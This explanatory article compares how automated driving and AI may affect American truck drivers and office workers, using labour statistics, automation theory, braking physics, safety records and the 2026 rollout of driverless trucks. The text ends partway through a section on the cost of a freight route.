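# Would automated driving leave truck drivers worse off than office workers?

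## What would it mean for truck drivers to be worse off than office workers?

In automated driving, sensors and software do some or all of the driving. The most automated form in freight is the driverless truck, which drives itself on set roads and in set conditions, with nobody on board responsible for driving. Roughly two million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living, and for most of the 2010s they were the standard example of workers whom automation would ruin. More recently, some economists and commentators have argued instead that driving is harder to automate than it looks and that office workers have more to lose.

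In the older scenario, automated driving eliminates trucking jobs, which pay a decent wage without requiring a degree, and many middle-aged drivers find no comparable work. Lawyers and managers prosper because software makes them more productive. In the reverse scenario, truck drivers keep their jobs, while a language model (software trained on huge amounts of text, which can write, summarise and program) does in minutes work that junior lawyers used to bill by the hour. Most of the evidence on either scenario comes from the United States.

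### Where the two pictures came from

The older picture draws heavily on *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine measures of how much a job depends on things like dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated. The estimate was 0.79 for heavy truck drivers and about 0.04 for lawyers. The main result was that 47% of American employment was in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which the paper classed as high risk.

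The 0.79 is the estimated probability that computer-controlled equipment could technically do a truck driver's work at some unspecified date, "perhaps a decade or two" away. People often misread it as a forecast that 79% of drivers will lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne's model gave some office jobs higher probabilities than truck driving, including 0.98 for bookkeeping clerks and 0.99 for data entry keyers.

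Political debate left out most of this. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic presidential nomination for 2020, often talked about truckers in his campaign and usually put their number at about 3.5 million. In August 2019 he tweeted that automation, not immigration, was taking American jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, replied in *Black and Hispanic men could face disproportionate job loss* that the general fear was exaggerated, since automation had never brought a long-term fall in the number of jobs. But it acknowledged that worry about transport might be warranted, and that black and Hispanic men, who made up more than a third of truck drivers, would suffer many of the job losses.

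The 3.5 million figure covers several kinds of driver. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the US government's annual count of jobs and pay by occupation, lists 3.45 million employees in the broad category of truck drivers and driver/sales workers in May 2025. Of these, 2.06 million drive heavy trucks, 983,000 drive light trucks and delivery vans, and 409,000 are driver/sales workers, who sell goods along a route. A self-driving tractor-trailer on a motorway doesn't directly threaten the jobs of people who carry parcels to front doors, and researchers dispute how many of the 2.06 million heavy-truck jobs it threatens.

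The argument that artificial intelligence threatens office workers more than truck drivers started partly as a joke. After OpenAI let outsiders try its language model GPT-3 in 2020, a writer for the truckers' magazine Overdrive told readers that artificial intelligence was more likely to take "my job, writing articles online, than yours driving trucks." The evidence then was a few passable and often comical samples of text. Language models have since improved enormously, and economists now make the argument seriously.

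Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is among the best known of them. In a Bloomberg column quoted in the essay *practicing my handwriting in 1439*, he predicted that AI could severely limit the status and earnings of people who work with words and symbols. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he went further in a May 2026 speech, saying that the people most at risk are Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners, who spent decades collecting elite credentials. "Those are actually the people who might lose," Cowen said. The explicit contrast with truck drivers is Lichtenberg's paraphrase, so it doesn't show that Cowen has a worked-out view about trucking.

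Cowen's claim is also narrower than it sounds. He expects most jobs to change, but he does not expect mass unemployment. He thinks the losers will be a small, very well-paid group of office workers, and much of their loss will be in status. He argued that people who fall in status suffer more psychologically than those who rise, and that losing status hurts more than losing income. He expects people with initiative to gain, including immigrants and workers in developing countries who never had access to the old credentials. Someone could accept this and still think that the average truck driver will do worse than the average accountant.

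### Drivers and office workers

A heavy truck driver here means someone who drives a tractor-trailer or other heavy goods vehicle for a living. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American in this job earned $28.19 an hour in May 2025, or about $58,600 for a full-time year. The median across all occupations was $24.51 an hour. These figures exclude overtime pay and the self-employed.

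Truck driving is quick to enter compared with other jobs at that wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers guide, *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, describes the usual path as a high school diploma, a course at a truck-driving school and a commercial driver's licence. Long-haul drivers, who move freight between distant cities, may be away from home for days or weeks. About 7% of drivers work for themselves, many of them as owner-operators who supply their own truck. A collapse in demand would reduce the value of an owner-operator's truck as well as their income.

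Part of the pay advantage comes from long hours. The Economic Policy Institute found that between 2016 and 2018, truck drivers earned 28.9% more a week than other workers with a high school education. Their hourly pay was only 11.2% higher, but they worked 48 hours a week, compared with about 42 for the others. A driver who moved to a 42-hour job would therefore earn less even at the same hourly rate, but would work about six fewer hours a week.

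Drivers are also fairly old. In 2025, half of the people in the broad truck-driving category were over 46.4 and 31% were 55 or older, according to *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, a set of tables from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. The category includes van drivers, so it is only a rough guide to the age of heavy truck drivers.

Office workers are a far larger and more mixed group than truck drivers, and include people in managerial, professional, technical and clerical jobs. The same tables show 71.3 million Americans in management and professional occupations in 2025, or 51.5 million after excluding 10.4 million healthcare practitioners and 9.5 million people in education, most of whom do not work in an office. Another 16.4 million work in office and administrative support, the category for clerical work, or about eight for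 every heavy truck driver.

Clerical and professional workers start from very different levels of pay. Median pay in May 2025 was $60.83 an hour in management and $39.74 in business and finance. Customer service representatives, one of the largest clerical occupations, averaged $46,590 a year, while heavy truck drivers averaged $59,710. The typical driver therefore earns less than half as much per hour as the typical manager, but well above what many customer service representatives earn.

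Clerks and professionals also have different prospects. Unemployment among management and professional workers averaged 2.5% in 2025, compared with 4.3% for the whole labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. In the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs, or 4%, between 2025 and 2035, the largest loss of any major group, while computer and mathematical jobs grow by 7.3%. These projections assume that technology advances at roughly its historical pace, which may well not hold for AI. Still, they give some reason to think drivers could end up better off than clerks and worse off than professionals, in which case the answer would depend on which office workers they are compared with.

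### Automating a task, eliminating a job

SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the scale that the industry uses for driving automation. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** the human does all the driving, with at most warnings or momentary help such as emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the system handles either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the system handles both, and the human watches the road throughout.
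- **Level 3:** the system drives under certain conditions, and the human may look away but must take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the system drives within set roads and conditions, and brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong.
- **Level 5:** the system can drive anywhere that a human could.

For employment, the most important difference is between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 3, the haulage company still needs someone in the cab for every mile. The work may become easier or duller, and its pay may change, but the job remains. At Level 4 the cab can be empty, but only on the roads and in the weather the system was designed for, so someone still has to drive any other part of the trip.

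Truck drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, keep records and deal with the people at either end, and somebody would still have to do that work. Automated driving would take over only one task, though the biggest, and its effect on the number of jobs depends on how many hours it replaces and how much freight grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless trucks take over 60% of the hours that heavy truck drivers now work. The same freight would then need 40% of the current human hours. But removing the driver's wage makes haulage cheaper, which attracts more freight. If freight grew by half, with the same split of work, human hours would recover to 60% of their current level. For employment to hold steady, freight would have to grow to two and a half times its current level, and lower prices alone seem unlikely to cause that much growth.

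In office work too, AI's effect on tasks can differ from its effect on employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts both customer service representatives and web developers in its top band for exposure, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Yet it projects that employment will fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers, according to the technology news site TechInformed. The Bureau explains in its technical notes that a new technology can change the mix of tasks within an occupation without changing overall demand for its workers.

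Displacement means losing a job because the employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished the position. An occupation can shrink with little displacement if employers stop replacing people who leave. For the decade from 2022 to 2032, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected about 241,200 openings a year for heavy truck drivers, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. If driverless trucks spread slowly, they could reduce those openings before they displace current drivers. The people who lost out would then be those who were never hired as drivers, and they would not appear in any count of displaced truckers. If driverless trucks spread quickly, attrition could absorb much less of the decline in jobs.

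Trucking employment also changes for reasons unrelated to automation. Employment in American truck transportation, including office staff and mechanics, fell by 125,200, or about 8%, between January 2023 and January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs* (2026). Driverless trucks were still rare during that period. Any estimate of the harm from automation has to exclude job losses that would have happened anyway.

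### Four ways to be worse off

People who argue about truckers and professionals often misunderstand each other because "worse off" can mean at least four things. The most common meaning is a higher chance of losing one's job. This is roughly what readers took from Frey and Osborne, and what Yang had in mind.

The size of the loss is a separate matter. The loss includes the pay a worker misses while looking for a new job, plus any shortfall in pay at the new job for as long as that shortfall lasts. A worker who finds similar work within a month has lost little, while one who spends a year unemployed and then takes a job at two-thirds of the old wage may never make up the difference.

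Workers who keep their jobs can lose as well. If a language model lets a beginner draft a decent contract, clients may no longer pay experienced lawyers their old rates, even if no firm dismisses anyone. Automation can also benefit workers, because taking over the routine part of a job sometimes makes the remaining part more valuable.

Workers can also lose status, which is the loss Cowen emphasizes most. A consultant could keep both job and salary and still feel a loss if the public stopped regarding the work as clever. That loss is hard to compare with a driver's lost wages. Cowen may be right that professionals feel a fall in status more keenly than a fall in income, but they can only make that comparison while they have enough income to live on. A driver who loses a trade after twenty years also loses status.

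The first three meanings fit into a single expression for the average loss in a group:

**expected loss = p × L + (1 − p) × w**

Here *p* is the chance that automation displaces a worker over some period, say ten years. *L* is the total loss that follows displacement, and *w* is the total pay loss over the same period for a worker who stays. If those who stay gain pay, *w* is negative. The formula leaves out status unless someone assigns it a monetary value.

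A group can face the higher *p* and still have the lower expected loss. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Drivers | Office workers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of displacement (*p*) | 30% | 15% |
| Loss if displaced (*L*) | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Pay loss of those who stay (*w*) | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $19,400 | $26,750 |
| Annual pay before automation | $60,000 | $120,000 |
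| Expected loss as a share of annual pay | 32% | 22% |

The average loss for drivers is 0.30 × $60,000 + 0.70 × $2,000 = $19,400. For office workers it is 0.15 × $150,000 + 0.85 × $5,000 = $26,750. The drivers are twice as likely to lose their jobs, but they lose less money on average. The two groups' average losses would be equal if the drivers' chance of displacement were about 43%.

The last row reverses the result, with drivers losing a larger share of their earlier pay than office workers. Dollars are the right unit for the total cost to the economy, but the share of pay is probably a better guide to whose life gets harder, since losing a third of a year's income does more damage to a household on $60,000 than to one on $120,000.

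Office workers could lose more in dollars even if few were displaced. If their *p* were cut to 5% and *w* raised to $15,000, figures that are also invented, their expected loss would be $21,750, still above the drivers' $19,400. This is close to the world Cowen describes, in which there is no mass unemployment but pay for expertise falls broadly.

An average also doesn't show how the loss is spread. The drivers' average loss in the table is $19,400, but three in ten lose $60,000 and the other seven lose $2,000. In the variant with 5% displacement, nineteen in twenty office workers each lose $15,000. Many people would judge the drivers' position worse even though their average loss is lower, because a minority of households bears nearly all of the loss.

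The three quantities are also not independent. If one company replaces a few drivers, those drivers can probably find work with another haulier, so *L* is small. If every large carrier does so within a few years, displaced drivers compete with each other for the remaining driving jobs. This competition raises *L* by lengthening their search, and raises *w* by holding down the pay of drivers who keep their jobs.

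## Why did driving prove harder to automate than many expected?

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which work computers would take over and which people would keep doing. One of their examples was a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver "confronts a wall of images and sounds", they wrote (quoted in the essay *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*), and must judge the size and position of oncoming cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and a traffic policeman. Levy and Murnane doubted that anyone could write down the rules for doing this, so they expected that computers would remain unable to make the turn.

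In the mid-2010s, the heads of Tesla, General Motors and Ford were among those who wrongly predicted fully self-driving cars within a few years, as Brunner (2026) recalls in *Who's Gonna Drive You Home?* Driverless taxis now make left turns every day in several American cities, so Levy and Murnane were wrong about what machines would eventually do, but they understood the difficulty better than the executives did.

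### Knowledge that drivers can't put into words

Levy and Murnane ranked tasks by how far people can reduce them to rules. Arithmetic was at one end. Mortgage lending turned out to be close to it because a bank can base a rule on a credit score, which predicts fairly well whether a borrower will repay. Driving was near the other end because it depends on recognising patterns.

The ranking came from a theory that the two had worked out with David Autor, a labour economist at MIT. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, whether mental or manual, and make workers more productive in problem-solving and complex communication. The theory fitted the recent past well. In the 1970s, long-haul drivers and double-entry bookkeepers were typically high school graduates. By 2003, software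 did most of the routine bookkeeping and hardly any of the driving.

Autor later named the underlying problem Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." An experienced driver can often sense that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. If asked how, the driver might mention the turn of a head or a change of pace, but couldn't give a rule precise enough for a programmer to use.

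Machine learning offers a way around this. Engineers collect a huge number of recordings of pedestrians, including what each one did next, and an algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its predictions match the recordings. Nobody has to state the rule. Levy and Murnane had good reason to think that programmers would never write the rules for a left turn, but that didn't mean computers would never make one. In 2018, the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind used driving as an example when he argued that economists who divide jobs into tasks have often underestimated machines.

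In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been evolving to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing effortless, so they underestimate how much computation it takes.

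Moravec's paradox gives a reason to doubt that jobs requiring less schooling will be automated first, so truck drivers won't necessarily be replaced before office workers such as lawyers. But it doesn't show when either job might be automated, and it describes what engineers have found difficult so far, which can change.

The last difficulty is that strange things happen on roads, and no programmer can list them all. Brunner, who teaches accountancy at the University of Illinois, calls this the problem of the last few percent, because construction zones, bad weather and unpredictable people turned out to matter far more than their frequency suggested. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each happens once in 100 million miles on average. Each kind is negligible by itself, but a truck would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. Nordqvist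 (2026), in *Driverless trucks move beyond trials*, reports that trucks using the system of Aurora, an American developer, are each running at a rate of more than 225,000 miles a year. At that rate, a truck would meet an odd event about every 16 days.

Testing alone can't remove the problem. A million miles of test driving would produce about 100 of these events, nearly all of different kinds, and leave roughly 99% of the kinds unseen. The system has to cope with events that resemble nothing in its training data, or at least detect that something is wrong and stop safely. A human driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows what a sofa is and that hitting one would be bad.

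### A truck at motorway speed

Suppose a loaded tractor-trailer is travelling at 65 miles an hour at night, and something dark is lying across its lane.

A driverless truck must first detect an object on the road, using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Conventional lidar times a pulse on its way out and back. Aurora's version sends out a shaped wave and compares it with the reflection, and according to the company it reaches about twice as far, as Melendez and Guerrero (2025) report in *Self-driving trucks transport goods on Texas freeways in expansion push*. The software must also classify the object, which is difficult because a plastic bag, a strip of tyre, a fallen ladder and a person lying down can all look like a low dark shape from far away.

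The software then has to predict what will happen over the next few seconds. A bag may blow away and a person may get up. The car in the next lane may swerve to avoid the same object and enter the space where the truck would have gone.

The truck must then choose whether to brake hard, change lanes or drive over the object, and each choice is right in some cases and dangerous in others. Braking hard for a bag risks a collision from behind. A sudden swerve can tip over a loaded trailer. Driving over a ladder may burst a tyre, and driving over a person could kill them.

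All of this must finish while the truck still has room to stop. The distance it needs is

**stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)**

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes bite and *a* is the deceleration. Sixty-five miles an hour is about 29 metres a second. Assume a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a heavy truck on a dry road. The truck covers 14.5 metres before braking and 105 metres while braking, or about 120 metres in total. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 2.5, it needs about 183 metres. A car in town at 25 miles an hour, braking at 7 metres per second squared after the same delay, stops in about 14.

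If the sensors detect the object at 250 metres, the software has about four and a half seconds to identify it before the truck must start braking on a dry road, and a little over two seconds on a wet one. A sensor range of only 100 metres would be too short for the truck, however good the software, though it would be ample for the car in town.

A mistake at motorway speed also does far more damage. An 80,000-pound truck at 65 miles an hour carries about 135 times the energy of a 4,000-pound car at 25. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) argues that this is why motorways proved hard to automate when many people expected them to be easy. Human drivers find motorways easy, even boring. But developers care less about how well the system performs on a typical mile than about how badly it can fail, and on a motorway it can fail catastrophically.

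Stopping doesn't always solve the problem either. When a driverless taxi meets a situation it can't handle on a city street, it can usually stop and contact a remote worker for guidance. A truck that stops on a motorway may block several lanes or other drivers' view of the road ahead. American rules assumed that a driver would climb out and place warning triangles behind the trailer. Fong (2026) reports in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* that the Department of Transportation now lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The truck also needs backup brakes and steering, because nobody is there to take over when a part fails. Melendez and Guerrero report that Daimler is building both into its driverless Freightliner, along with software that brings the truck to a safe stop after a failure.

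A police officer directing traffic around a crash poses a different problem. Traffic is slow and stopping is easy, but the software has to tell the officer from a bystander, and work out whether a wave means "go" or "slow down" and whether it is meant for the truck or the car beside it. Then it may have to break a rule it normally follows, for instance by driving on the hard shoulder. Levy and Murnane's traffic policeman was therefore a good example. Fong expects vision-language models, which can interpret images in words, to help with unusual scenes like this, although they still seem too slow for real-time driving. A slow model or a remote worker has more time to interpret an officer's signal than to respond to debris at 65 miles an hour.

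City streets therefore present many more puzzles per mile than motorways, but mistakes on motorways have worse consequences. Companies disagree about which to avoid. The head of Torc Robotics, in which Daimler owns a stake, told Melendez and Guerrero that driving a big truck in a city is "the right job for humans". Aurora's trucks already drive some city streets, including 7 miles to and from the motorway in Houston, according to the company's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

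Regulation also caused some of the delay. Fong lists it as the first barrier because trucks cross state lines, so a developer had to satisfy several authorities with no national framework, while a taxi company could start in one city with favourable rules. Developers also ran out of money. In 2021 investors valued the developer TuSimple at $8.5 billion, and one of its trucks drove 80 miles in Arizona with nobody in the cab. The next year a TuSimple truck hit a motorway divider, and the company later closed its American operations.

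### How many miles would prove a truck safe?

About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2022, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Because deaths are so rare per mile, an automated vehicle has to drive a very long way before anyone can tell whether it has a lower death rate than human drivers.

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in *n* miles, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below 3/*n*. The rule follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which equals 5% when *rn* is almost exactly 3. To show that a system's death rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a death, or about 474 million with one death.

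A system exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. Even a system ten times safer would have at least one death over that distance about a quarter of the time. No developer can drive that far before launch, so developers must decide whether to remove the driver using other evidence, such as simulations, track tests and less serious crashes.

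Less serious crashes are much more useful statistically because they are much more common. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven enough miles to use data on them.

### What the safety records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, using police records and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash regardless of fault. Serious injuries or deaths occurred in 95% fewer crashes than expected, which works out at about 3 crashes against 58. Crashes with any injury were 82% lower. The largest single reduction in numbers was at intersections:

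| Type of crash causing injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo produced these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It raises the human injury count to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which makes its own record look better by comparison. This is reasonable, since driverless operators have to report nearly everything, but the gap in reporting may differ from city to city. Without the correction, Waymo would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't include this correction.

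The strong version of the 2004 claim now seems wrong. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. Intersections were supposed to be too hard for computers, because a driver there has to interpret a crowded scene and predict what other people will do. The cars also rarely hit pedestrians, whose movements are about as hard to put into rules as anything on the road. Polanyi's and Moravec's paradoxes may explain why driving took so long to automate, but they don't show that machines can't drive.

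The objection about rare situations has weakened but not disappeared. Waymo argues that at millions of miles a week, its cars regularly meet situations that an individual driver might see once in a lifetime, and that its crash rate couldn't be so low if the cars handled those situations badly. This seems right for the streets where it operates. But Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities has much snow. Remote workers also give the cars extra information in some confusing situations, so the record partly reflects human judgement about the strangest cases.

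Waymo also cannot yet test deaths separately. It has driven almost as far as a fleet with no deaths would need to under the rule of three, but it says the distance is still too short for a statistically significant result in the areas where it operates, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. To help fill this gap, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The Waymo system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can only test the situations its designers include.

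Applying these results to trucks takes some care. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, where driverless trucks do most of their driving, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Its benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A driverless truck replaces a professional with a special licence, so the fair benchmark would be professional truck drivers on the same motorways rather than average motorists.

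Aurora's driverless trucks have a good but short safety record. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) reported no collisions attributed to its system. The trucks had driven about 440,000 miles by June, according to Paxton. Nordqvist reports that they had passed 500,000 driverless miles by early October 2026, which is less than a five-hundredth of Waymo's distance.

Even if Aurora's trucks had been in no collisions of any kind over those 440,000 miles, the rule of three would only put their crash rate below 6.8 per million miles. Waymo quotes a 2022 American average, for all vehicles on all roads, of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver would have nearly a one in four chance of covering 440,000 miles without a crash. The real evidence is weaker still, because collisions "attributed to its system" are a narrower category than all collisions.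 Aurora's trucks may well be much safer than human drivers, but they would need to drive many more miles to show it.

The gap could close quickly. If Aurora had 1,000 trucks each driving 225,000 miles a year, they would cover 300 million miles in 16 months. That doesn't include the time Aurora needs to put that many trucks on the road. But Aurora can overcome a shortage of miles just by running more trucks, which would not be enough if the trucks couldn't interpret the road.

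### Why office work can tolerate more mistakes

Offices began using language models while the models still made many errors. Brunner's explanation is that driving demands near-total reliability, whereas an office can get much of the value of AI while a person reviews its work. If a model drafts a bad letter, someone can correct it or ask for another before it goes out, but a truck's driving can't be reviewed and redone in this way.

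The difference in reliability leads to a difference in labour saved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clerk takes 60 minutes to write a report. A model drafts it in seconds and the clerk checks it in 5 minutes, but one draft in ten is unusable and the clerk has to write that report from scratch. The average time falls to 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 minutes, a saving of more than 80% even though the model fails one time in ten.

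A truck whose software failed one time in ten would be dangerous. Even one that failed once in 10,000 miles would need a person watching the road throughout, so the haulier would save no labour. In office work, an imperfect model can save labour immediately, and the savings can grow as it improves. This is probably the best argument that AI will reach office workers sooner than truck drivers, and it holds even if driving takes no more intelligence than writing reports.

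However, office mistakes can also be rare and ruinous. A wrong figure in a drug trial can harm patients, and an error in a loan agreement may go unnoticed until the borrower defaults years later. Checking helps only if the checker looks for the error and can spot it. Two lawyers could have looked up the court cases that ChatGPT gave them but didn't, and in 2023 a federal judge in New York fined them and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief full of made-up cases.

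But people often get several chances to catch an office error, as the New York case also shows. The opposing lawyers couldn't find the cited cases, and the judge never relied on them. If one document in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten reduces that to one in a thousand, and a second reviewer can reduce it further if the two don't miss the same errors. Where errors are hard to spot and serious, as in some medical and financial work, employers have the same reason as hauliers to keep a person in charge. Much clerical work has neither problem, so clerks are more exposed to automation than professionals in this respect.

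Brunner thinks the last few percent will protect many office jobs too, and cites radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon do better. Demand for them has since grown, even though many use AI. But the comparison with driving is a little too comforting. In some places the last few percent once seemed impossible to overcome and protected human drivers for some years, but driverless taxis now run there.

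### Hard for machines, common among people

People who say that driving is "hard" often conflate how hard it is for a machine, how few people can do it, and how well it pays. Driving has been hard for machines for decades, but most American adults learn to do it, usually as teenagers, and ordinary driving jobs don't pay especially well.

In other work too, a task's difficulty for machines, its scarcity as a human skill and its pay do not always go together. Folding laundry is very hard for a robot, but nearly everyone can do it and it pays badly. Before electronic computers, observatories and armies employed people to do long calculations by hand. Few people could do this quickly and without mistakes, yet it was among the first skills that machines took over. A task's difficulty for a machine depends on sensors, data and algorithms, while its scarcity among people depends on talent and training,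 so there is no reason for the two to match.

Fewer people can drive a heavy truck than a car, since it takes a course and a commercial licence. Experienced truckers also know things that a course can't teach, some of them valuable and hard to replace. A commenter quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will truckers be automated?* pointed out in 2018 that truckers learn the quirks of their routes and how to get a large vehicle into an awkward loading dock. But many more people could learn to follow a motorway at 65 miles an hour if the pay were good enough, even though engineers took a long time to automate that skill.

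Moravec's paradox therefore protects drivers' jobs better than it protects their pay. Hauliers have to employ people while machines can't do the work, but each driver still competes with everyone else who could get the licence. Surgeons' jobs and pay are both protected, at least for now, because surgery is hard for machines and few people can do it. Drivers are protected only by the difficulty of automating their work, and they will lose that protection on roads where driverless trucks become reliable enough to run with an empty cab.

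## How far have driverless trucks got, and how fast could they spread?

Very few heavy trucks run on American motorways with nobody on board. Aurora had a handful in late July 2026. Kodiak, another American developer, was still preparing its first motorway run with an empty cab at the start of December. Both companies have orders or plans for hundreds of trucks, but they have often fallen well short of what they planned.

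### Trucks on the road in 2026

Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, the parent company of the truck makers Kenworth and Peterbilt, asked it to put observers back in the cabs, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Trucking Dive reports that Paccar asked because it was concerned about prototype parts. The software still did the driving, so Aurora kept counting the miles as driverless. Most of the half-million miles in its safety record therefore probably had a person in the cab.

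To get round Paccar's request, Aurora bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering firm Roush to fit them with its equipment. On July 29, 2026, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, told investors that Aurora had 25 trucks operating, "a handful" of them the new Internationals. Paccar had said the day before that it did not yet plan to take people out of its automated trucks. Far fewer than 25 Aurora trucks could therefore run with an empty cab.

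These trucks run on a few long, mostly straight roads. Aurora started between Dallas and Houston, then added Fort Worth to El Paso and an extension to Phoenix. Early in 2026 it announced seven more routes and estimated that they brought the truck traffic it could serve to 3.6 billion miles a year, according to AllMind's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. That is about what 33,000 ordinary long-haul trucks drive in a year. Aurora's customers include the carriers Hirschbach and Charger Logistics and the food distributor McLane. TribLive reports that people still load, fuel and inspect the trucks, and that Aurora's staff monitor the trips remotely.

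Kodiak has more trucks with empty cabs, but they do a different job. Since December 2024 it has run driverless trucks for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer-owned trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work there, according to *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Those trucks travel slowly, which avoids the stopping-distance problem that makes motorways dangerous. When Kodiak hauls freight for J.B. Hunt, Werner and other customers, a safety driver is on board.

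WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026) reports that Volvo and Waabi, a Canadian developer, began carrying freight between the two cities in October 2026. Volvo planned to start driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027, so these runs probably still had someone in the cab.

In China, too, driverless trucks are most advanced away from public motorways. In May 2025 the state power company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks to work at an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. On motorways, the developer Pony.ai has tested convoys in which a truck with a person on board leads several others. Using one driver for several trucks would cut almost as many jobs as removing drivers altogether.

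### Two targets for the end of 2026

Urmson said in July that Aurora would have "a couple of hundred trucks operating" by the end of the year. The latest available count is the 25 he gave then, so nothing yet confirms that the company has reached its target. The schedule was always tight, because Aurora expected 20 to 25 Internationals by the end of September and would then have to add 50 to 60 trucks a month in the last quarter. Roush aimed to produce trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year, or 83 a month, but only by the end of the year, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

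Aurora's revenue forecast also suggests that most of the trucks would come late in 2026. The company expected 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $20 million a quarter, but forecast only $8 million for the last quarter of 2026, about what 80 trucks would earn in a full quarter.

Kodiak aimed to begin driverless motorway service before the end of 2026, hauling IKEA freight between the Dallas and Houston areas. The launch depends on a safety case, which is a documented argument, based on evidence, that the system can operate safely on a given set of roads. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported in September that the trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control. Kodiak's own measure of progress on the safety case rose from 96% at the end of September to 99% on October 30, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's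 *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026).

At October's pace, the last point would have taken about ten days. A month later, Kodiak had still not launched. On December 1, Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, described the company as nearing its motorway debut. Kodiak may still meet the deadline, but it could do so with one truck on one route, which would be little evidence of how soon it can run a large fleet.

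Orders for later years are bigger and vary in how firm they are. In October, DTL Transport, a Californian carrier, signed a binding agreement to put Kodiak's system in 75 trucks, but the announcement gave no schedule. Hirschbach plans to add 500 Aurora trucks in 2027 and 2028 under a memorandum of understanding, which is normally a statement of intent, not a purchase contract.

### What one lane costs

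The trucking route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, which takes about 18 hours to drive at an average of 55 miles an hour. American rules let a driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, so a driver working alone needs about 29 hours, including a short break. A driverless truck that stops once for fuel needs about 19 hours.

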